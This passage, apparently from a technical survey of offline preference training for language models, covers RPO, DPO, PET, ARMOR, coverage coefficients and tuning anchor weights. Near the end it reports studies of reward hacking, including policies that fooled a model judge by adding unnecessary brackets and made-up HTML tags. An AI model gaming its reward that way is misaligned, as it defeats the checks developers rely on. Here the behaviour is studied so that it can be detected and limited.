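Anyone who copies the weight of 0.005 should check how the code applies it. In the formula, the imitation loss has a weight of $\eta\beta$. The published settings list "eta" as 0.01 and 0.05, which conflicts with the text, and the label probably refers to $\beta$. If so, the actual weights would be 0.00005 and 0.00025.

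In a later comparison on smaller models, however, RPO did worse than DPO. In one set of results from Xu and colleagues' tests of PET, RPO's summaries beat the human ones 34.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for DPO's. RPO also trailed DPO on film reviews.

Xu and colleagues used the original project's RPO code and say they kept published settings. A weight chosen for 7-billion-parameter chatbots may not suit a small summariser, which could explain part of the gap. One weight worked for both models in the Zephyr experiments, but if RPO needs retuning for each task, it is less convenient than those results suggest. Together, the two sets of experiments support testing an imitation loss, which takes little extra work, but they don't show that it usually beats DPO.

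### Pessimism and closeness to the reference

Fisch and colleagues arrive at imitation by asking which policy a pessimist should choose when several reward functions are plausible. Each plausible reward function has its own best policy under the KL penalty. If the starting model is also the comparison policy, their second theorem states that relative pessimism selects whichever of these policies has the smallest

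$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference's outputs, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the trained policy's. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising the imitation loss on samples from the reference.

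The connection follows from the RPO derivation. When $\pi_{\text{base}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the predicted lead of a reward function's best policy over the reference equals $\beta$ times the forward KL divergence between them, so the most pessimistic reward function is the one whose best policy is closest to the reference. The set of reward functions must again include averages of its members. If the set contained only the two opposed functions from the earlier example and the reference were evenly split, the safest choice would be the reference itself, which is not the best policy for either function.

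Adding forward KL to DPO also stops the policy from driving rejected answers to zero probability. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simplified version that imitates both answers in each pair, treating both as samples from the reference. If the imitation loss has weight $\gamma$, the policy's predicted probability that the preferred answer wins levels off at

$$1-\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.001$, the limit is 99%. RPO as Liu and colleagues ran it has no such limit, because it imitates only the preferred answers.

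Fisch and colleagues' main method brings back an explicit reward model. They train one on the comparisons, then fit the policy's log-ratios to its scores by minimising

$$\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Reward distillation trains the policy so that its implied reward gap between two answers matches the reward model's. If the reward model scores one answer 2 points above the other, training aims for an implied gap of exactly 2, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap. The pessimistic version adds the forward KL term and can use several reward models, matching whichever one the policy already fits best.

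They tested these methods on TL;DR summaries with deliberately biased data. A reward model relabelled every comparison and served as the true reward for evaluation. The longer summary won 61% of these relabelled comparisons. They drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets that differed in how often the longer summary won.

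| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Longer summary wins at most 50% of pairs | Every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and the pessimistic ensemble generally did best |
| Longer summary wins more than 60% of pairs | Distillation from a single reward model did best |

When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched reward models that had learned a preference for long ones. The ensemble therefore helped partly because its designers knew which bias to vary. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training did not help.

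The variant closest to RPO was DPO with the forward KL term and no distillation. It did no better than the distillation methods, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself was important. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for explicit reward models than for imitation. On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons without the added bias, all the differences were small. The pessimistic ensemble won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

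### Imitation losses in published recipes

The influential *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) adds an imitation loss to DPO when training models to reason. The model writes several chains of reasoning for each question, and checking their final answers gives pairs of better and worse attempts. The model trained on these pairs then produces the attempts for the next round. The method outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO. The imitation targets are the model's own successful attempts, so they are less risky than human answers that may be worse than the model's or contain facts missing from the prompt.

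*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) cites this work as evidence that the imitation loss is essential, and explains the loss as a constraint. Minimising the DPO loss subject to a limit on the imitation loss leads to the same weighted sum of the two. The imitation term keeps the preferred answer's reward from falling, while the DPO term widens the gap to the rejected answer's reward. Meta also trained its Llama 3 models (2024) using DPO with an imitation loss on the preferred answers, at a weight of 0.2.

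*Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) compares DPO with DPOP, which adds a term to support the preferred answer's probability. Giving this term a weight of 0.5 reduced the fall in that probability, and a weight of 5 prevented it throughout training. But even at 0.5, the model ranked fewer pairs correctly than under plain DPO. This drop in ranking accuracy may matter less than it seems, since better ranking does not always mean better text.

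Comparing imitation weights across recipes requires reading the code, because some programs sum the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and others average them. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.2 on the average equals a weight of 0.001 on the sum.

### Doing without a reference model

If an imitation loss already ties the policy to good answers, a developer might drop the reference model altogether. ORPO does this by merging supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. As *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) presents it, ORPO maximises

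$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)+\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{1-\pi(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{1-\pi(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term trains the policy to imitate the preferred answer. This keeps the policy near the dataset, as the reference model does in DPO. SimPO has neither a reference model nor an imitation loss, and compares the two answers' probabilities after adjusting for length. CPO also compares the two answers' probabilities, but adds an imitation loss. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, giving the imitation loss a weight of 0.5 lessened the fall in preferred-answer probability seen with SimPO, while a weight of 1 considerably reduced ranking accuracy.

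The main argument against the reference model is that it can reduce the training weight on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. Suppose the reference gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the preferred one, and training has reduced this ratio to 2.7. The policy still favours the rejected answer, but because it has improved on the reference, DPO with $\beta=1$ gives the pair a weight of only 0.12. Without the reference, the weight would be 0.73. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They found that the reference favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even when the reference was a SimPO-trained model.

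That share probably overstates the problem because it is based on the probability of whole answers, which falls with every added word. A reference can therefore favour a rejected answer merely because it is shorter. The reference also helps keep training stable, so Yuan and colleagues drop it only where it favours the rejected answer. Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference's log-probability gap with zero whenever that gap is negative. Across their tests, HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO.

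Removing the reference model doesn't prevent preferred answers from losing probability either, since Im and colleagues observed the fall in both DPO and SimPO. They object that an imitation loss raises preferred answers unconditionally, and instead penalise changes in the pair's combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^2$$

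The bars mark length-adjusted probabilities. In the example with three answers, a strong penalty would keep the combined probability of $a$ and $b$ at 90%, so the policy could move all of $b$'s probability to $a$ while $c$ stayed at 10%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. The penalty needs the starting model's probabilities, even when added to SimPO.

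## Checking that the data cover the reference and the improvement sought

A method that guarantees no loss against its reference may still return the reference unchanged. To improve on the reference, the learner needs data that show some other policy, called the target, to be better. This requires good coverage of the target and, less obviously, of the reference. As before, the true reward function must also be among the candidates, and the trained model must be able to represent both policies.

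### Coverage of one policy

The coefficient $C^\pi$ from the first section is the largest ratio of an output's probability under $\pi$ to its frequency in the data. It becomes infinite as soon as $\pi$ might give one answer that the dataset lacks, even if a reward model could judge that answer correctly from similar ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a more forgiving measure for ARMOR, based on the errors of the candidate world models:

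$$C_{\mathcal M}(\pi)=\sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}[\,e_M(x,y)\,]}{\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,e_M(x,y)\,]}$$

Here $e_M(x,y)$ is the squared error of model $M$ in predicting the reward and the next state after action $y$ in state $x$. For each candidate model, we divide its average error on the state-action pairs that $\pi$ would produce by its average error on the recorded pairs. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If it is 4, no candidate's average error under $\pi$ is more than four times its average error on the data. The coefficient never exceeds the largest ratio of a pair's probability under $\pi$ to its probability in the data, and it can be far smaller. If each candidate's error is the same for every pair, the coefficient is 1, even for a policy whose actions never occur in the records.

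### Coverage of a pair of policies

Preference data reveal only differences in reward, so coverage has to involve two policies at once. Zhan and colleagues write $\Delta_r(y,y')=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$ for the gap between two answers under a reward function $r$, and $\Delta^*$ for the true gap. Their coefficient is

$$C_{\text{pref}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}})=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[\,\Delta^*(y,y')-\Delta_r(y,y')\,]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(y_0,y_1)\sim D}\big[(\Delta^*(y_0,y_1)-\Delta_r(y_0,y_1))^2\big]}}\right\}$$

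The numerator is the amount by which $r$ understates the target's lead over the comparison policy. The denominator is the typical error of $r$ on the pairs annotators compared. If the coefficient is large, a reward function can look accurate on the dataset and still badly understate that lead.

Suppose the target always gives answer $a$ and the comparison policy always gives $b$. If a tenth of the comparisons pair $a$ with $b$, and the candidate reward functions agree about all the others, the coefficient is $1/\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 3.2. Under the same assumption, it is infinite if no comparisons pair $a$ with $b$. The coefficient can still be finite without direct comparisons if the data link the two answers indirectly. For example, if half the comparisons pair $a$ with a third answer and half pair that answer with $b$, the coefficient is at most 2.

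FREEHAND's shortfall against the target is at most

$$C_{\text{pref}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}})\;\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $c$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little a choice reveals when one answer is much better. Annotators then nearly always pick the better answer, whether it leads by 4 points or by 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if all rewards lie within 1 point of each other, and about 150 if they lie within 5.

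### Why poor coverage of either policy loosens the bound

Theorem 2 of the ARMOR paper compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any target $\pi$ in the policy class:

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\Big(\sqrt{C_{\mathcal M}(\pi)}+\sqrt{C_{\mathcal M}(\pi_{\text{base}})}\Big)\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Both coefficients appear because ARMOR ranks policies by their smallest plausible lead over the reference. It chooses another policy over the target only if that policy's smallest plausible lead is at least as large. The trained policy therefore falls short of the target by at most the difference between the target's true lead and its smallest plausible lead. The target's lead is its value minus the reference's value, so an error in either value can make the lead look too small.

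If both coefficients are 1, the sum in brackets is 2. Raising either coefficient to 100 makes the sum 11, which loosens the bound by a factor of 5.5. Restoring the original bound then takes about 30 times as much data. Choosing the behaviour policy as the reference keeps the reference's coefficient at 1.

This is consistent with the guarantee that ARMOR never does worse than its reference, however poor the coverage, because that guarantee concerns only one target, the reference itself. The reference's lead over itself is zero under every world model, so ARMOR cannot understate it. Theorem 2 adds the errors in the two policies' values separately, so it does not account for this cancellation. Zhan and colleagues' coefficient considers the two policies jointly and falls to zero when they are the same.

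The reference's coverage matters for any other target. In the corridor example, ARMOR would still have followed its uncovered reference to the right even with unlimited records of leftward trips.

### When the data do not cover the reference

The three answers $h$, $a$ and $b$ show the same problem in preference data. Both reward models score $a$ exactly 0.1 above $h$, as they would if annotators had compared those two answers many times. Their scores for $b$ differ, which could happen if nobody had compared $b$ with any other answer.

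| | $h$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over $b$, first reward model | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Gain over $b$, second reward model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Smallest gain over $b$ | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Smallest gain over $h$ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

With $h$ as the comparison policy, the method moves to $a$. With $b$ as the comparison policy, every alternative could be worse than $b$, so the method returns $b$ and learns nothing from the data. If the second reward model is the true one, $b$ is 0.6 worse than $a$. The first model fits the recorded comparisons equally well but understates $a$'s advantage over $b$ by 0.7, so the coverage coefficient is infinite. The guarantee still holds, but only in the sense that the returned policy is no worse than the uncovered reference, which is $b$ itself.

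Comparisons of $h$ with $b$ would help show which model is right, because people would choose $h$ about 62% of the time if the second model is right and 45% of the time if the first is. A hundred such comparisons would usually be enough. More comparisons of $a$ with $h$ would not help. A developer with a small labelling budget should therefore spend some of it on pairs that include the reference answers.

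The alternative is a reference that the dataset covers automatically. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for using the preferred answers as the reference in RPO. Each comparison contains one preferred answer, so half the answers in the data are preferred ones, and so no answer can be more than twice as common among them as in the whole dataset.

### What the bounds for RPO and PET mean in practice

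For rewards between 0 and $R$, Liu and colleagues prove that the theoretical version of RPO satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N},\qquad \iota=\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}$$

where $C$ is Zhan and colleagues' coefficient. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to bring the bound down to a fifth of the reward range, with $\iota=3$ and without the KL term.

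| Reward range $R$ | Coverage coefficient $C$ | Shortfall allowed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 65,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 6.7 billion |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 170 billion |

The first row is close to the size of UltraFeedback, but a range of 1 means people prefer the best possible answer to the worst only 73% of the time. With a range of 5, they prefer it about 99% of the time, which is more realistic for a correct answer against nonsense. The value $\iota=3$ is also generous, because at $\delta=0.05$ it corresponds to about 400 distinct reward functions, far fewer than a neural network can represent.

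These numbers are a poor basis for planning a dataset, because much of their size comes from slack in the proof. RPO's bound contains $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 for a range of 5, while FREEHAND's has $\kappa$, about 150, in the same place. Replacing $(1+e^R)^2$ with $\kappa$ in RPO's bound, and changing nothing else, would reduce the 6.7 billion to about 300,000.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound for PET with the same form but no KL term. Their rewards run from $-R$ to $R$, so a range of 5 means $R=2.5$, and the same calculation gives about 410,000 comparisons. The two proofs follow similar steps, but their results differ by a factor of about 16,000 for the same range, so the constants mean little. Xu and colleagues call their bound tighter because it lacks the KL term, but in the third row of the table, a divergence of 100 would raise RPO's bound by only about 0.1%.

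The bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter most. The required data grow exponentially with the reward range but only logarithmically with the number of candidate reward functions. Coverage matters more in RPO's bound, which grows with $C^2$, than in FREEHAND's, which grows with $C$. In RPO, a reward function with typical error $e$ on the compared pairs can understate the target's lead by at most $Ce$, but it incurs a penalty for poor fit proportional to $e^2/\eta$. The most damaging trade-off between the two understates the lead by an amount proportional to $\eta C^2$. A smaller $\eta$ would suit poor coverage better, but the theorem's choice of $\eta$ does not depend on $C$.

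PET's restriction to best-of-$n$ targets limits the coverage problem. With 64 samples, no answer can become more than 64 times as probable as it was under the model that generated the samples. If the dataset's pairs and the reference answers were ordinary samples from that model, the coefficient would be at most $\sqrt{64}$, or 8. But in the experiments the reference used a temperature of 0.1 and the sampled answers were drawn at 0.7, so the reference may give some answers far more often than ordinary sampling does. Xu and colleagues print the coefficient without the square root in its denominator, but they credit the definition to Zhan and colleagues, so the omission is probably a misprint.

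### Limits for every offline method

Better algorithms could remove the slack in these bounds, but not the dependence on coverage. Let $C_{\text{tr}}$ be the largest ratio of a complete trajectory's probability under the target to its probability under the first source of data. Zhan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short by about

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{tr}}-1,\;\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{tr}}-1}{N}}\right\}$$

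up to a constant. If $C_{\text{tr}}=101$ and there are 10,000 comparisons, this is 0.1. FREEHAND's upper bound grows with $C_{\text{tr}}$ and shrinks with $N$ in nearly the same way, so pessimism is close to the best that any method can do here.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a related lower bound for all methods that learn only from fixed comparisons, including DPO. The bound assumes that the answers come from the starting model. If they come from another model, the bound depends on how well that model covers the target. The paper also cites worst-case results in which the number of samples needed is about equal to the target's coverage coefficient, which grows exponentially as the KL weight falls.

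Covering single steps is easier than covering whole trajectories, but it isn't always enough. Suppose a task has two steps, with actions A and B available at each. Half the trajectories in the data take A then B, and the rest take B then A. Each action makes up half the records at each step, so the per-step coefficient for always taking A is only 2. But comparing the two trajectories shows only whether choosing A over B helps more at the first step or the second. A could still be the better action at both steps or the worse one at both. Zhan and colleagues prove that in cases like this the shortfall need not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

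Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that per-step coverage is enough if the same behaviour policy generates both trajectories in each pair and chooses actions based only on the current state. In the example, such a policy would sometimes take A twice, and comparisons with those trajectories would reveal A's value at each step. This is consistent with the result of Zhan and colleagues, who allow data sources that don't reveal the relevant differences.

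Ren and Xie's result helps little with text. The state at each word is everything written so far, so the per-step ratio at the last word is already the ratio for the whole answer. If a policy makes each word 10% more probable than the data source did, a 200-word answer becomes about 190 million times more probable. Offline training on text therefore relies on the reward model to judge new answers correctly from similar ones.

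Ren and Xie also study tasks where a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, such as writing a proof, where one wrong line makes the whole proof invalid. They construct problems with a per-step coefficient of at most 2 in which keeping the shortfall below ⅛ takes at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, where $H$ is the number of steps, or about 270 million trajectories for 30 steps. The data may contain every correct action many times but almost never a complete success. Developers who train agents on such tasks should therefore check the data for complete successes, not just good individual actions.

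In tasks with several steps, good coverage and a nearly known value function may not be enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs a task with only four candidate value functions, one of them correct. The first action leads to one of two regions. In the good region, the recorded final action is the best one, while in the other the learner would have to guess between two untried actions. The learner can't tell from the candidates which first action leads to the good region. With enough states and nearly equal first rewards, it can't tell from the records either, so no fixed number of records is enough for every version of the task.

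One remedy is to penalise distance from a reference policy. Under further conditions, the data needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in earlier work, and the data need not come from the reference. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, these rates give 100 and 10,000, before constants. However, the error is measured on the penalised objective, so the reference and the penalty's weight still limit how good the resulting policy can be.

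### Checks to run before training

Nobody can compute these coefficients exactly for a language model, because they depend on the unknown true reward. But a developer can look for the gaps in the data that make them large. This requires the references and a sample of candidate answers that represent the improvement sought, such as answers from a stronger model or the best of several samples from the starting model.

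**Likelihood under a model of the data.** The developer fine-tunes a small model on most of the dataset's answers, both preferred and rejected, and holds out the rest. The developer then uses it to compute the average log-probability per token of the references, the candidates and the held-out answers. If 60% of the references score below the 5th percentile of the held-out answers, most references are unlike the answers annotators judged. A low score can be a false alarm, because an unusual style may not confuse the reward model. A high score can also mislead, because a false claim in ordinary wording may score high.

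For a rougher check of coverage in their robot experiments, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a policy on the data alone. They took a large gap between this policy and the reference as a hint that the data didn't cover the reference. But a policy can also fall short of its reference because training went badly, so a gap doesn't prove that coverage is poor.

**Differences in features.** The reward model's internal features allow a closer approximation. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(x,y)$, a version of Zhan and colleagues' coefficient that uses the recorded pairs is at most

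$$\sqrt{d^{\top}\Sigma_D^{-1}d},\qquad d=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')]$$

where $\Sigma_D$ describes how the features differ within the dataset's pairs. If candidates differ from references by 1 in a feature that typically differs by 2 within recorded pairs, that feature contributes 0.5. If recorded pairs typically differ by only 0.1, it contributes 10, and learning about it takes about 400 times as many comparisons. The calculation needs no new labels. Opposite differences on different prompts cancel in $d$, so the developer should repeat it for each type of prompt.

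If the dataset's answers came from the starting model, fresh samples from that model can be used to estimate how well the data cover the policy that a given KL weight $\beta$ would produce. Each sample gets the weight $w=e^{\hat r/\beta}$, and the mean of $w^2$ divided by the square of the mean of $w$ estimates $C_{\text{avg}}^\pi$. If 20 of 1,000 samples for a prompt share nearly all the weight equally, the estimate is about 50. An estimate close to the number of samples means that too few were drawn.

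In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use the same weights to predict the reward gain before any training. In their tests on summarisation and safety, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough, though the estimates settled more slowly at low KL weights. The results support using the weights to predict reward, but the paper doesn't test them as a coverage check.

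The developer trains several reward models and measures how much they disagree about each candidate's lead over the reference. The comparison must use leads because absolute scores are arbitrary. In the three-answer example, the two reward models differ by 0.8 on the score of $h$ but agree exactly on the lead of $a$ over $h$. They differ by 0.7 on the lead of $b$ over $h$, which correctly identifies $b$ as the answer the data don't cover. To learn how much disagreement is normal, the developer measures it on pairs held back from the dataset.

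Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models may share errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any shared error. Going from 4 models to 16 roughly halves the effect of the independent errors. Models that start from the same base model are likely to share mistakes, so it's better to vary the base model and the data than only the random seed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test ensembles, but they cite experiments by Thomas Coste and colleagues, in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, in which shared errors persisted. Those experiments used the ensemble as the reward during training, rather than using disagreement to predict trouble beforehand.

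Good coverage of answers does not help with prompts that are missing from the training data. Liu and colleagues extend RPO's guarantee to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If coding questions make up 1% of training prompts but 20% of real ones, the ratio is at least 20, and offsetting a ratio of 20 takes 400 times as many comparisons. The extension holds only when the target is the best policy on every prompt, because with a weaker target, gains on some prompts could hide losses on others.

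One study checked the overlap by using an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers, then plotting the two directions in which the training prompts varied most. The prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 appeared to overlap with the training prompts. This is weak evidence, because prompts that overlap in two directions can easily differ in the others, and the plot does not measure how much more common a kind of prompt is in use than in training. A more sensitive check is to train a classifier to distinguish prompts from actual use from training prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a prompt a 95% chance of coming from actual use, that kind of prompt is about 19 times as common in use as in training.

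**A true reward outside the model class.** None of these checks detects a quality that no candidate reward function can represent. The harm is limited if the method keeps a candidate that comes close. If that candidate misjudges every lead by at most 0.2, the trained policy can be at most 0.2 worse than its reference. But the method's tolerance for excess loss must be large enough to keep the candidate. In ARMOR, a candidate whose log-probabilities are wrong by 0.001 per record could accumulate an excess loss of 1,000 over a million records, while the logarithm that sets ARMOR's usual tolerance was only about 17 in the earlier example.

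Held-out human choices between references and candidates can show whether the reward model overrates the candidates. If it predicts that people will prefer the candidates 60% of the time but they do so only 45% of the time, it overrates them by roughly 0.6 in log-odds. Training on more such comparisons should shrink the error. If the error persists, the model class is probably the cause.

A developer can also test the whole procedure with a large reward model in place of human annotators, as Aouad and colleagues and Fisch and colleagues did. The large model labels the training data and, after training, scores the policy and the references. A smaller reward model fitted to those labels usually can't reproduce the large model exactly, so the test shows whether the policy still matches its references when the true reward lies outside the class of rewards the smaller model can represent.

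## Setting the strength of the anchor and recognising a bad setting

Once the references and the data pass these checks, the developer has to decide how strong the anchor should be. Every method has a weight for this, but a larger value makes some methods more cautious and others less so.

### Which way each weight runs

| Method | Weight | What it controls | A larger value is | Cautious end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
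| CQL | $\alpha$ | How far training lowers the policy's actions and raises recorded ones | More conservative | Large |
| ATAC | $\omega$ ($\beta$ in the paper) | The critic's penalty for disagreeing with recorded rewards | Less conservative | 0 |
| ARMOR, in theory | $\alpha$ | How badly a world model may fit the records | More conservative | Large |
| ARMOR, as run | $\beta$ | The penalty on the critic's and world model's errors | Less conservative | Near 0 |
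| DPO | $\beta$ | The tie to the reference model | More conservative | Large |
| RPO | $\eta$ | The imitation loss, which has weight $\eta\beta$ | More conservative | Large |
| PET | $\beta$ | The reward model's penalty for misfitting the comparisons | Less conservative | Near 0 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 holds a DPO policy closer to its reference but makes PET's reward model less pessimistic. The effect of raising a setting can also reverse within one paper. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' theory, raising the limit on how badly a world model may fit the data admits worse models. Their practical algorithm replaces the limit with a penalty, and raising the penalty excludes those models.

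A KL weight that works with one reward model may not work with another, even when the method stays the same. If one reward model's scores are five times as large as another's, a KL weight of 0.5 with the first has the same effect as 0.1 with the second.

### Tuning from the safe end

Cheng and colleagues suggest starting ATAC at $\omega=0$, where the rewards don't affect the critic and the policy imitates the data. The developer then raises $\omega$ in steps, measures each policy's performance in deployment, and stops when it drops. Such measurement normally exposes patients or customers to the policy, but ATAC's guarantee of doing no worse than the recorded behaviour covers each policy tried, unless $\omega$ is very large.

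ATAC trains two critics. When the policy was trained on the lower of their two scores, as in some other algorithms, training at small $\omega$ swung back and forth between the critics, so Cheng and colleagues trained the policy on just one. At large $\omega$, the usual way of computing the critic's error could make training diverge. They kept training stable by averaging this error with a second version that takes its targets from the current critic.

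The developer should first test the most cautious setting, where the policy nearly imitates the reference. ATAC fell short of the recorded behaviour on the human demonstrations with a simulated hand, even with its best $\omega$. If near-imitation can't match the reference, the developer has no safe point from which to loosen the anchor, and should check whether the policy's input is missing information or the model is too small to copy the reference.

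Training length matters as well as the anchor's weight. On Hopper data collected by a half-trained policy, ATAC's final policy scored 85.6, while the best of nine checkpoints saved during training scored 102.8. Picking the highest of nine noisy scores exaggerates the difference, but a developer should still save several checkpoints at each setting.

For DPO, the same procedure might mean training at $\beta=1$, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, each time from the same starting model so that drift does not carry over between runs. Human raters or an independent judge compare each policy's answers with the references. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five points, so a two-point drop is no reason to stop. DPO lacks ATAC's guarantee, and Rashidinejad and Tian showed that it can make a good starting model worse, so the intermediate policies need testing before any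 user sees them.

With ARMOR's theoretical weight, the developer can lower $\alpha$ from a large value in the same way, but only down to the threshold in ARMOR's theorem.

### Signs of a bad setting

| Sign | Anchor is probably | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward rises while judged quality falls | Too weak | The judge has biases of its own |
| Quality peaks early in training and then declines | Too weak | The learning rate is too high |
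| Preferred answers lose probability | Too weak | A few tokens account for the drop and the text is fine |
| Answers grow long, repeat themselves or fail to end | Too weak | The references are long too |
| The policy is no better than its reference | Too strong | The data don't cover anything better |
| The reference's mistakes reappear | Too strong | The preference labels reward the same mistakes |
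| Quality rises when the anchor is loosened | Too strong | The difference is within the margin of error |

The point at which an anchor becomes too strong depends on how far the reward can be trusted. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the final answer and its format, and the other was a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

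| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's result by eight points with the rule. When the larger policy was trained with the judge and no penalty, it ended far below where it began. In the runs without the penalty, the judge's scores rose steeply while accuracy peaked early, and the policies learned to confuse the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags.

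In the last column, a penalty on the squared size of the policy's gradient replaces the KL penalty. This gradient measures how steeply the estimated reward changes as the policy's parameters change. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards tend to be narrow peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. In their unpenalised runs with a judge, the gradient grew as the hacking began. A developer can watch for this growth during training without extra labels, but a reward model may also be wrong over a broad, flat region, where the gradient would not reveal the error.

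A single weight can be too weak in some cases and too strong in others. Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is not pessimistic enough about some policies close to the starting model, and too pessimistic about some good ones far from it. PET's policy is an example of the second kind, since it wrote good summaries without a KL penalty at a divergence of 114. If a policy exploits the reward on some prompts and copies the reference's mistakes on others, raising or lowering the weight will make one of the two problems worse, so the developer needs a better reward model or more comparisons.

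### *Pessimism's Paradox*

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a stronger anchor can backfire when training continues after the offline stage. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback three times, with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Further training on GSM8K problems then raised each model's average score from three small reward models, also fitted to UltraFeedback. They measured true performance as the share of correct final answers.

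Their measure of damage compares the estimated reward $\hat r_t$ at step $t$ with the accuracy $a_t$, each relative to its starting value:

$$\text{damage}=\int_0^T\max\left(\frac{\hat r_t}{|\hat r_0|+\varepsilon}-\frac{a_t}{a_0+\varepsilon},\;0\right)dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. They argue that a high $\beta$ concentrates the policy on a few kinds of answer, and that later training then quickly finds answers among them that the reward models misjudge.

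The evidence for the ordering is weak. Three results can fall in six orders, so a steady rise would appear one time in six even if $\beta$ had no effect. The paper nevertheless reports the correlation as significant at the 5% level, and it reports no repeated runs or error bars for the damage.

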